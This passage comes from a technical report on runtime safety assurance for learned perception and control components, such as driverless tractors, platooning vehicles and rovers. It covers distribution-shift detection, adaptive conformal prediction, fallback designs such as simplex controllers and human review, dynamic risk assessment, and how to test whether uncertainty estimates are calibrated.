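| 120 images | 2 minutes | 0.03 | 2% |

A two-minute window produces very few false alarms, but a machine moving at 3 metres per second travels 360 metres in that time. A batch distance can therefore reveal gradual changes but is too slow to protect the next person in the tractor's path. It also misses isolated unusual images, because one image in a window of 120 changes each share by less than one percentage point. False alarms would be more frequent than in the table if a passing cloud darkened many images in a row.

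In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) offer a way to choose the window and the threshold. Using a driving simulator, they calculated that SafeML needed 91 samples to detect a difference reliably, and added a margin to reach 120 frames, or four seconds of driving. They then raised the threshold in small steps and compared true with false alarms. The test was fairly easy, since it compared batches in which every frame was misclassified with batches in which 80% were correct. Even so, the results were much worse for simulated drivers who sped and ignored traffic signs than for moderate drivers.

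Aslansefat and colleagues also hoped to estimate a classifier's accuracy from the distance, without knowing the right answers, but such estimates can be badly wrong. For a simple classifier on one artificial data set, the accuracy estimated from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 77%, while the lowest true accuracy in their tests was 51%.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports that other researchers have since extended SafeML to time series and used it in drone inspections of offshore wind turbines. Setting the threshold remains a challenge, according to *Q-SafeML* (2025). The SafeML project's documentation gives no batch size or threshold that is safe for every application.

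### Whether these checks catch the errors that matter

Unfamiliar inputs are only one source of the wrong outputs a machine needs protection from. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They tested it on 54 combinations of image data and neural network. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to deceive the network.

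The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brighter images reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejects all of the brighter images discards four correct answers for every wrong one.

In practice, the share of missed errors could be far higher than 7%, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If half of 2,000 images show the new kind, the perfect detector misses 60 of the 1,060 errors, or 6%. If only ten in every 1,000 do, it misses about 59 of every 69 errors, or 86%. A machine that mostly stays within its conditions of use is closer to the second case.

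The runway experiment shows what imperfect detectors achieve. By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images, some of which were outside the flight limits. Besides the flight limits and the image-property detector, Dario and colleagues tested a check that rejects an image if the network's internal values fall outside the range they had for correct detections in training. Their results imply these figures:

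| Checks in use | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight limits | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The system caught 48% of the errors but had to reject 41% of the images to do so, and its results on the rest were only slightly more reliable than before. The image-property detector did little better than random rejection, which would have caught about 19% of the errors. Only the check on internal values was clearly more selective, catching twice as many errors as random rejection.

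The image-property detector was more useful on degraded images. With the heaviest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and this detector rejected them all, whereas the check on internal values caught only 6% of the errors. But in thick fog the image-property detector rejected 95% of images, even though the network was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues conclude that these checks reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

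Developers can do better by training a monitor on the component's actual failures. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied a network that found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. When out-of-distribution detectors removed suspicious images, the network still found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the remaining ones. The researchers trained their own monitor on examples in which the network had missed someone. It compares the network's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. When this monitor removed the suspicious images, the network found 84.5% of the people in the rest. All the monitors used thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate.

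The new monitor's advantage shrank when the images changed. In cartoons, sketches, tattoos and other unusual material, it raised the share of people the network found from 29.1% to 34.2%. In rain, snow and fog, which matter more for cars and tractors, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this adds.

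*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check on internal values. The method identifies the internal features that a landing network relies on, then rejects an output if those features are absent. It is meant to catch images that look normal and produce a confident output even though the features are absent.

### Responding to a change after release

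When a check detects a change, someone has to find the cause. Hodge and colleagues list several causes outside the learned component, such as a blurred camera, a loose sensor mounting, or Fahrenheit readings fed to software written for Celsius. These faults need to be repaired. Monitoring has to cover both short and long periods, because the lights in a warehouse can fail suddenly, while crops around a farm robot grow over weeks.

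If the surroundings have changed, the quickest response is to restrict the conditions of use. A tractor maker that discovers a problem with snow can prohibit driverless work when snow is on the ground. This reduces availability but requires no new data.

Recalibration means labelling new images and calculating new error bounds. With the wrapper's method, a bound of 1% at 99.9% confidence requires about 690 snow images on which the detector makes no errors. The detector makes as many mistakes as before, but the estimates are valid again, so the handler can respond correctly.

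Sometimes familiar conditions have merely become more common. The detector from the beginning of this report has an error rate of 0.2% in clear weather and 8.2% in fog. If fog rises from 10% to 40% of its working time, its average error rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. Developers can correct for this without new labels by multiplying the weight of each foggy calibration image by four and that of each clear image by two thirds. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes this kind of reweighting for conformal prediction. The method requires an accurate estimate of how the conditions have changed, and the relationship between inputs and correct answers must have stayed the same. It cannot help with snow if the calibration data contain none. A wrapper that already has a separate leaf for fog does not need the correction, because its bound for fog is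 still valid.

Of these three responses, only retraining can reduce the detector's errors, but it takes the most work. Retraining can also make correct answers wrong, so developers have to test and calibrate the detector again. Hodge and colleagues point out that developers may also have to retrain the out-of-distribution detector and update the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. For regulated products, the authorities may have to approve the new version. A maker might therefore restrict use immediately, recalibrate once it has enough labelled images, and retrain only if the new bound is too high.

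### Adaptive conformal prediction

Standard conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which fails when conditions change over time. Gibbs and Candès remove this assumption by adjusting the prediction sets after every answer. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ is the setting for prediction number t, the next setting is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. A lower setting produces larger sets. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts.

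Suppose a hospital forecasts a band for a patient's potassium level every morning and measures the level at noon. It sets a target miss rate of 10% and uses the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used. If the first band misses the measured value, the miss-rate setting falls from 0.1 to 0.0955 and the next band tends to be wider. Each success raises the setting by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss, which matches the target of one miss in ten forecasts.

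After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

however the data change. In the hospital example this is 181/T, so it takes about 18,100 forecasts to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to about 1,900 forecasts, but the width of the bands then fluctuates more. The method often adapts much faster than this worst case. In tests on share prices, it kept coverage close to 90% over two-year periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the ordinary method failed.

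*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one because it covers only the average over the whole series. A method could miss the true value repeatedly during the first week of a new disease and still meet its target over the year. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) provides bounds for shorter periods and a method that adapts to the size of the change.

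The adjustment also requires the correct answer after each prediction. A hospital laboratory can supply it within hours, but a tractor that fails to detect a person gets no correction unless another sensor detects the person or there is an accident.

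## Choosing what the system does when it is uncertain

Designers choose in advance which fallback the uncertainty handler uses, and this choice largely determines how much work is lost and how much road space or staff time the handling takes up.

| Fallback | Works when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use the worst-case value | One value is safe whatever the truth is | The learned component brings no benefit at that moment |
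| Widen the safety margin | The uncertain output is a quantity, such as distance or grip | Space or time, which grows with the uncertainty |
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | That controller can still recover from the present state | Extra equipment and poorer performance |
| Slow down or stop | Standing still is safe and there is room to stop | Lost production, or danger from traffic behind |
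| Ask a person | Someone has enough time and information to decide | The person's time, and their mistakes |

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) lists similar fallbacks for robots and adds confinement to a restricted region. Designers can also combine fallbacks. A driverless tractor might slow down when its person detector is moderately uncertain, stop when it is very uncertain, and ask the farmer before moving again. A patient deterioration alarm has no output that is always safe, so the software often has to ask a nurse.

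### Four patterns for handling an uncertain value

Worst-case values and safety margins suit measured quantities such as the road grip of the leading vehicle in a convoy. The dangerous error there is an estimate that is too low. Groß and colleagues describe four patterns for handling such an estimate, which result from two design decisions:

| | Fixed limit on uncertainty | Limit depends on the situation |
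|---|---|---|
| One value with its uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| An uncertainty for every possible value | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

Suppose the component's best estimate of the friction coefficient is 0.8, its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the acceptable uncertainty is one in 100,000. The leader's friction coefficient can be at most 1.1.

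An uncertainty supervisor receives a single value and the probability that it is too low, so the component has to add a margin to its best estimate before passing it on. If the component outputs 0.86, there is a 0.13% probability that the true friction is higher, so the supervisor rejects the value and substitutes 1.1. If it outputs 0.90, the probability is about 0.00003%, and the supervisor passes the value on unchanged.

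A safety margin selector receives the probability of every possible friction value and picks the lowest value that meets the limit, here 0.885. The difference from a fixed margin matters more when conditions change. On snow, the best estimate might be 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A component that always adds 0.1 would report 0.51, which has a 2.3% chance of being too low, so the supervisor would fall back to 1.1. The selector would choose 0.62, still making some use of the estimate.

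The adaptive patterns work the same way but also use information about the situation, such as the speed or whether a driver is watching, to adjust the limit. For example, designers might accept more uncertainty at low speed because a collision at walking pace usually does less harm than one at 80 km/h.

### The platooning simulation

Groß and colleagues tested the patterns in a simulation of such convoys, a practice known as platooning. They used an existing formula for the distance that a follower must keep. If both vehicles travel at speed v, and the leader's tyres rather than its brakes limit how hard it can stop, the formula is

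d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2gμ),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is its highest acceleration, b is the braking it can always achieve, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the leader's friction coefficient. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, on the pessimistic assumption that it accelerates until it reacts. The last term is the leader's braking distance.

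A follower travelling at 20 metres per second needs 33.4 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and an invented braking value of 6.5 metres per second squared. A leader at the same speed with a friction coefficient of 1.1 needs 18.5 metres, so the worst-case gap is 14.9 metres. With the selector's value of 0.885, the leader needs 23.0 metres and the gap shrinks to 10.4 metres.

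The simulation averaged such distances over different speeds and weather conditions. It compared the four patterns with a permanent worst-case assumption and with a single uncertainty estimate that the designer fixes in advance:

| Method | Mean friction assumed | Mean distance, 0.1 s reaction | Mean distance, 0.8 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.100 | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Fixed estimate | 1.060 | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
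| Uncertainty supervisor | 1.011 | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 1.000 | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 0.922 | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 0.913 | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern shortens the distance by 4.3 metres with either reaction time. This is a reduction of about 29% with the short reaction time, which represents an automatic controller, and about 13% with the longer one, which is closer to a human driver's. The percentages differ because the slower reaction adds nearly 19 metres that no friction estimate can remove.

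Groß and colleagues suggest that the 13% reduction could increase road capacity by about the same amount under ideal conditions. That seems too high, because vehicles also take up space. For lorries 16 metres long, the space per vehicle would fall from 49.4 to 45.0 metres, which makes room for about 10% more lorries.

The margin selector brings the vehicles about two metres closer together than the supervisor does, and adapting the limit to the situation brings them only another 27 centimetres closer. A designer could therefore keep a fixed limit, which is easier to justify, and lose little.

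These results depend on assumptions rather than measurements of a working component. The researchers took typical friction values from published measurements, from 0.8 on dry asphalt to 0.14 on ice or standing water. They assumed a frequency for each condition and normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation from 0.02 on perfect roads to 0.075 on ice. They also assumed that the acceptable uncertainty is 10⁻⁵ for the half of the time when a driver supervises the controller, and 10⁻⁶ otherwise.

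The assumption of a normal distribution matters greatly at such low limits because the result depends on errors that occur once in 100,000 or a million cases. A real component might have a faulty sensor or meet an unusual road surface more often than that. Counting errors would be safer, but the best bound from the traffic-sign wrapper described earlier was 0.72%, or 720 times the more lenient limit. A supervisor using such an estimator would replace every value with the worst case, and the follower would gain nothing.

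The component also has to be accurate. With a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the patterns improved on the worst case. With very accurate components, the saving was large and the choice of limit hardly affected it.

A system with several uncertain inputs has to divide the acceptable uncertainty among them. If friction and the leader's speed both come from learned components, the designer could allow each of them half of the total. This wastes part of the allowance when one input uses little of its half and the other slightly exceeds its own. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying a single handler to the resulting distance. They leave open how to handle errors that depend on one another, across components or over time.

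In *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (2023), Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues passed uncertainty from one network to the next in a simulated drone. One network interprets the camera image and another steers the drone through a series of gates. When the first network also passed on its epistemic uncertainty, the drone flew through an average of 19.8 gates on moderately irregular tracks, compared with 17.7 without it. However, the uncertainty estimates for the steering commands became less accurate, with calibration error rising from 0.0013 to 0.0070. Better performance alone is therefore not evidence that an uncertainty handler can rely on the estimates.

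### Switching to a simpler controller

The simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, combines two controllers. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, although nobody can prove that it is safe. When a monitor detects danger, it gives control to a simple backup whose behaviour engineers can verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The backup can be so simple because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it does not have to match everything the main controller can do.

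In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement into a small rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. The monitor and the backup use only a laser scanner, because it measures distance directly and needs no learned component to interpret its data. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the backup limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. In the zone closest to the obstacle, the backup stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can take over again.

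When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor without colliding. They had to make the side zones smaller than the front zones because larger side zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. The design also requires special software to keep the two controllers separate on one computer, which makes development much more complicated.

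The rover's monitor responds to physical distance and does not use an uncertainty estimate. It can therefore protect the rover even when the network is wrong with high confidence, if the scanner detects the obstacle. Nesti and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for future work. An estimate could serve as an additional trigger, making the rover slow down before an obstacle is close.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover. The states from which the backup can recover are called its region of attraction. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) needs 14 metres to stop if its backup controller can brake at 7 metres per second squared, but 49 metres on a slippery road where it achieves only 2 metres per second squared. A designer who fixes one region for all roads has to assume a slippery road, so the backup would often take over when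 the main controller still had plenty of room.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this drawback by calculating the region from the current context and choosing among several backup controllers. In path-following tests, the system remained safe despite deliberate faults. However, safety now depends on knowing the context. If the car mistakes ice for dry asphalt, it will switch 35 metres too late.

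The system also needs a rule for switching back to the main controller. If a handler switches whenever uncertainty crosses 1%, an estimate that fluctuates around 1% will make the machine alternate rapidly between controllers. Designers can prevent this by using two thresholds, for example switching to the backup above 1% and returning to the main controller only below 0.2%.

### Backup perception

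A backup controller is of little use if it cannot detect the obstacle. Perception Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out to improve, adds a simple obstacle detector that uses a laser scanner and geometric rules. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it can detect an object 0.7 metres tall from 50 metres away, but one 0.3 metres tall only from 10 metres. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and reacts instantly, it can travel at up to 95 km/h and still stop for the taller object, but at no more than about 43 km/h for the shorter one. This guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is.

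Perception Simplex stops the car completely whenever the main system has missed an obstacle that the backup classifies as dangerous. Because the backup has no lane information, the car also stops for harmless obstacles beside the road. Synergistic Simplex lets the backup use the learned component's lane detection, so that the car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

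Bansal and colleagues compared the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs of each design in each situation. They made the main system blind to one stationary obstacle:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Completed every run |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 10% of runs |
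| Backup with lane information | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 70% of runs |

Using the lane information recovered much of the lost availability, although a run took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. In a separate simulator, the backup reported the obstacle to the main planner before intervening. The planner found a safe way past in 29 of 39 runs, so stopping was often unnecessary when the planner had time to respond.

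These safety guarantees hold only if obstacles stand still or move away and the sensors work, so they do not cover a pedestrian who crosses the road, as in Tempe. The use of lane information also depends on the argument that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent because neither uses the other's output. But in the experiment both came from the same network and the same sensors, so low sun or a blocked lens could affect both. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that such common causes make redundant components less effective. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the lane information can make the backup ignore an obstacle it would otherwise have stopped for. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this added risk but exclude it from the guarantee.

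A separate fallback may make the learned part easier to change. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that developers can retrain or replace the part that proposes actions without a new safety argument, as long as they leave the certified check and the fallback untouched. This would save a lot of work on a planner, but less on a person detector whose output the check uses, because retraining the detector would change the check.

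### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down is often a good response to moderate uncertainty because braking distance increases with the square of the speed. If the orchard robot is moving at 3 metres per second and detects a person one second late, it travels 5.3 metres before it stops. At half that speed it travels only 2.1 metres, and its camera can take twice as many images over the same distance. However, the robot also takes twice as long to cover the same ground.

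A machine has to reach a safe position before it stops. A tractor should not stop on a level crossing, and a robot arm should not stop while it is pressing someone against a table. In one method from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the machine stores the most recent plan known to end safely and follows it if the main controller's next proposal fails a check, so no one has to verify a separate backup controller in advance. *Planning to Stop* (2026) distinguishes emergency braking along a path already checked, which is a safe way to abandon a movement, from reaching the intended stopping place.

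A machine can be safe at every moment and still be unable to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A farm robot could use a similar check before it takes a detour around an object it is uncertain about, because it would still end up stopped if the detour drained its battery.

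### Asking a person

A person can use knowledge that the software lacks, but needs time to understand the situation. At level 3 of the standard classification of driving automation, drivers may take their eyes off the road but must take over when the car alerts them. Schneider and colleagues report that many doubt whether this is practical, because perception systems may not detect problems far enough ahead to give drivers the time they need. If a driver needs ten seconds to become fully aware of the traffic, a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in that time. The car must either detect the problem at that distance or have another fallback for those ten seconds. Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on the driver, which Schneider and colleagues consider the cleaner concept.

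A hospital usually has more time, so workload is a bigger constraint. Suppose a specialist reviews every scan that the software marks as uncertain, which takes two minutes on average. If scans arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives these waits:

| Uncertain scans per hour | Share of the specialist's time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
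| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |

Sending 80% more scans to the specialist makes the average wait nine times as long. A stricter limit on uncertainty can therefore delay the urgent cases it was meant to protect. The designer has to account for the number of available reviewers when setting the limit, or sort the queue by urgency.

People also make mistakes, and these count towards the final failure rate. Suppose the tractor discussed earlier, whose detector misses one person in 1,000 and whose handler flags 99% of those misses, now shows the doubtful images to a remote operator. If the operator wrongly tells it to continue in 5% of the cases where someone is there, the tractor fails to react in

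0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

of encounters, six times the limit. The operator would have to be almost perfect for the tractor to stay close to it.

Over-reliance makes this harder. If 99 out of 100 requests turn out to be false alarms, an operator may start approving them with little thought. If requests are rare, the operator may stop paying attention, as the one in Tempe did. Designers can reduce the danger by stopping the machine before it sends a request, so that the operator is not under time pressure, and by requiring a second view from another camera before it restarts. Zheng and colleagues describe robots that would estimate a person's workload, attention and trust from behaviour, eye movements or brain signals, and adjust how much they do on their own. These estimates would also be uncertain, so the system would need a fallback for a person who only appears to be paying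 attention.

### Adjusting the limit to the risk

A fixed limit on uncertainty has to be strict enough for the most dangerous situation, so it is stricter than necessary in most others. Schneider and colleagues propose dynamic risk management, in which a machine continually assesses the danger around it and its own ability to cope, and adjusts its behaviour to match. In a convoy, fog might make the camera less reliable, and heavy traffic might make sudden braking more likely. Either could justify increasing the distance between vehicles. Designers have to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice, once as reduced ability and again as greater danger.

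Schneider and colleagues keep a simple conventional safeguard as the last layer, so that safety doesn't ultimately depend on the more complex parts of this scheme, which may themselves use learned models. They hope the other layers work well enough that the safeguard is rarely needed.

SINADRA, a framework that Reich and Trapp introduced in 2020, assesses the external danger with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each connection. The network includes clues that come before a change in behaviour, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, whereas many other methods rely on how vehicles are already moving.

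Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle ahead brakes hard within the next few seconds with a probability of 5% if a pedestrian is waiting and 0.1% if not. If the camera puts the probability of a waiting pedestrian at 60%, the probability of hard braking is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.1% = 3.04%.

The vehicle behind can increase its distance before the brake lights come on, even though it is not sure there is a pedestrian. In *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) implemented the method as open-source software. The software first identifies the type of situation, then predicts what others intend to do, generates their possible paths and calculates the risk. They demonstrated it in a driving simulator by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front would brake. Fraunhofer IESE has also applied dynamic risk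 assessment to robots that work alongside people in warehouses, in a project with Hitachi.

ReSonAte, from Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, uses a bow-tie diagram instead. Threats stand on the left of such a diagram, loss of control in the middle and harm on the right, with protective barriers in between. In the driving example, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that should slow the car down, and the second is automatic emergency braking. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two threats occur, P₁ and P₂ the probabilities that the network handles them, and P₃ the probability that emergency braking works, the collision rate is

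[R₁(1 − P₁) + R₂(1 − P₂)] × (1 − P₃).

The probabilities change with the weather and with warnings from monitors. Suppose the car meets one pedestrian and two vehicles a minute. In clear weather the network handles 90% of them and emergency braking prevents 80% of the remaining collisions, which gives 0.06 collisions a minute. If a blurred camera and rain reduce these figures to 60% and 70%, the rate rises sixfold to 0.36. The car could stop once the rate passes a chosen threshold.

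Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte's estimates in 608 simulated scenes. The estimates matched the observed collisions much better than a constant rate equal to the true average for those scenes. Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high. The simulated car crashed about 50 times an hour on average, so the test shows that ReSonAte can distinguish bad conditions from very bad ones, but not whether a calculated risk of 10⁻⁸ an hour would be correct.

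The calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs take much longer and increased the time for each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 3.9 metres in the extra 0.193 seconds, which is nearly the distance that the platooning patterns saved.

### Conditional certificates for a tractor and baler

On a farm, the acceptable risk may also depend on which machines work together. A round baler can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, so that the baler picks up hay at the best rate. The machines may come from different manufacturers, and there are too many combinations to analyse each one in advance. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Experts check the safety argument for each machine during development and record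 what the machine can guarantee under which conditions. The machines then evaluate these conditions when the farmer connects them.

One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while it stands still to eject a bale. Near houses, where bystanders are more common, the function that prevents this needs AgPL d. Elsewhere, AgPL c is enough. The baler's certificate offers three levels of operation:

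- **Full automation** is available everywhere if the tractor and other equipment meet the stricter requirement.
- **Restricted automation** is available only in certain areas, or with other constraints, if they meet the less strict one.
- **Basic operation** is always available, but the baler cannot steer automatically or make the tractor start from standstill.

The conditions combine yes-or-no statements. For example, restricted automation might require "the tractor guarantees AgPL c" and "the GPS position is away from housing". Each machine determines its own guarantees and passes them to the baler, which selects the best level that those guarantees support. In this example, the baler's manufacturer is by convention responsible for the safety of the whole combination.

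This approach lets a less capable tractor work automatically in a remote field, but the GPS check becomes part of the safety function and must be dependable too. A yes-or-no condition also discards information. If a camera's acceptable error probability is 1%, the certificate treats 0.9% and 0.001% alike. Schneider and colleagues suggest in their 2024 overview that future versions could calculate with probabilities.

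### Dividing situations too finely

A manufacturer could misuse situation-dependent limits to obtain a lower integrity level. If people are in a tractor's danger zone for 5% of its operating time, the exposure rating in ISO 25119 is 3. If the manufacturer splits that exposure evenly across ten kinds of field, each accounts for 0.5% of the total operating time and receives a rating of 2. The required integrity level might then fall for all ten, although nobody is any safer. ISO 26262 forbids this in cars. Groß and colleagues quote clause 6.4.2.7 of Part 3, which requires that the level of detail "does not lead to an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL".

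In the baler example, the manufacturer avoids this mistake if it calculates exposure separately for the time spent in each area. In a remote field, people might be nearby for 0.5% of the hours worked there, compared with 10% near houses. The lower rating then reflects a real difference in risk. As a further safeguard, the manufacturer can add up the expected harm over all situations and compare the total with what a single fixed limit would allow.

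The platooning simulation would need such a check. Its limit is 10⁻⁵ when a driver supervises and 10⁻⁶ otherwise, so with equal time in each, the average limit is 5.5 times the stricter one. The more lenient limit is justified only if the driver prevents at least nine in ten of the collisions that would otherwise follow from a wrong estimate. With a gap of about ten metres, a driver has little time to do so, and the adaptive limit saves only 27 centimetres.

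The system can also misjudge which situation it is in. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that even whether it is raining or dark may be uncertain, and that monitors usually report only whether a constraint holds, not the probability of failure. The system has to recognise its situation more reliably when the limits for different situations are further apart. Suppose a tractor applies a limit of 10⁻⁶ near houses and 10⁻⁵ elsewhere, and on 1% of the occasions when it is near houses, it wrongly concludes that it is in a remote field. Its average limit near houses rises by only 9%. If the limit for remote fields were 10⁻³, the same mistake would raise the average to about eleven times the intended limit.

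## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates hold

A handler that slows a tractor when uncertainty exceeds 1% protects people only if 1% means about one error in 100. An assessor can check this by running the learned component and its estimator on labelled test cases and comparing the stated error probabilities with the observed error rates. The assessor also has to test whether the handler and the machine respond to a correct warning in time.

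### Scoring the estimates

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person detector processes 10,000 test cases and its estimator gives one of three values for each:

| Stated error probability | Cases | Errors | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |

A calibration plot shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed error rate on the vertical axis, so perfect estimates lie on the diagonal. Here the estimator is too cautious for the 1% group, which lies below the diagonal, and overconfident for the 20% group, which lies above it. An uncertainty wrapper outputs upper bounds, so most of its points should lie below the diagonal.

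The Brier score, which the traffic-sign study also used, is 0.0405 in this example. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives a formula that splits it into three parts:

Brier score = p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − uᵢ)²

Here p̄ is the overall error rate, wᵢ is the share of cases in group i, pᵢ is that group's observed error rate and uᵢ is its stated one. Groß and colleagues call the parts variance, resolution and unreliability:

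| Part | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0475 | Depends only on how often the detector errs, so no estimator can change it |
| Resolution | 0.0085 | How well the estimator separates risky cases from safe ones; higher is better |
| Unreliability | 0.0015 | How far the stated probabilities are from the observed rates; lower is better |

A well-calibrated estimator can still be useless to a handler. One that gave 5% for every case would have an unreliability of zero, but its resolution would also be zero.

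Nearly all the unreliability in the example comes from the 20% group, where the estimator is overconfident. Assessors should report overconfidence separately, as Jöckel and colleagues did for blood cells, because it endangers people, while excessive caution mainly reduces availability. They also need enough cases in each group. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives formulas for the sampling error of all three parts of the score. With 1,000 cases, the observed rate of 32% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the overconfidence is clear. With 25 cases, the standard error would be 9 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

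A risk–coverage curve shows how much rejecting uncertain outputs lowers the error rate among those the handler accepts. Rejecting the 20% group, which contains a tenth of all cases, lowers the error rate among the rest from 5% to 2%. Rejecting the 5% group as well lowers it to 0.5%, but the machine then uses its fallback in 40% of cases. Random rejection would leave the error rate at 5%, and a perfect estimator would reduce it to zero by rejecting only the 5% of cases that are wrong.

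All these measures can miss a subgroup whose uncertainty is dangerously underestimated. Suppose 100 of the 6,000 cases in the 1% group show someone kneeling, and the detector misses 20 of these people but makes only ten errors on the other 5,900 cases. The group's error rate is still 0.5%, so the plot, the Brier score and the curve do not change. Yet the detector misses 20% of kneeling people, 20 times the estimated rate, and even a handler that rejects 40% of cases accepts all 20 misses. The assessor can find this problem only by labelling posture in the test data and scoring each posture separately.

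For prediction sets and bands, the corresponding measure is coverage, which the assessor should report overall and for the worst subgroup. The lowest figure is partly due to chance. If true coverage is 90% in each of 20 subgroups with 50 cases each, the lowest observed coverage will typically be about 82%. The assessor should therefore retest any subgroup with suspiciously low coverage on fresh data.

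### What the test data must look like

Test cases must not have been used to develop any part of the system, including the calibration and the handler's thresholds. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) used separate images for training, deciding when to stop training, calibration and choosing thresholds. They then tested the system on images not used in any of these steps.

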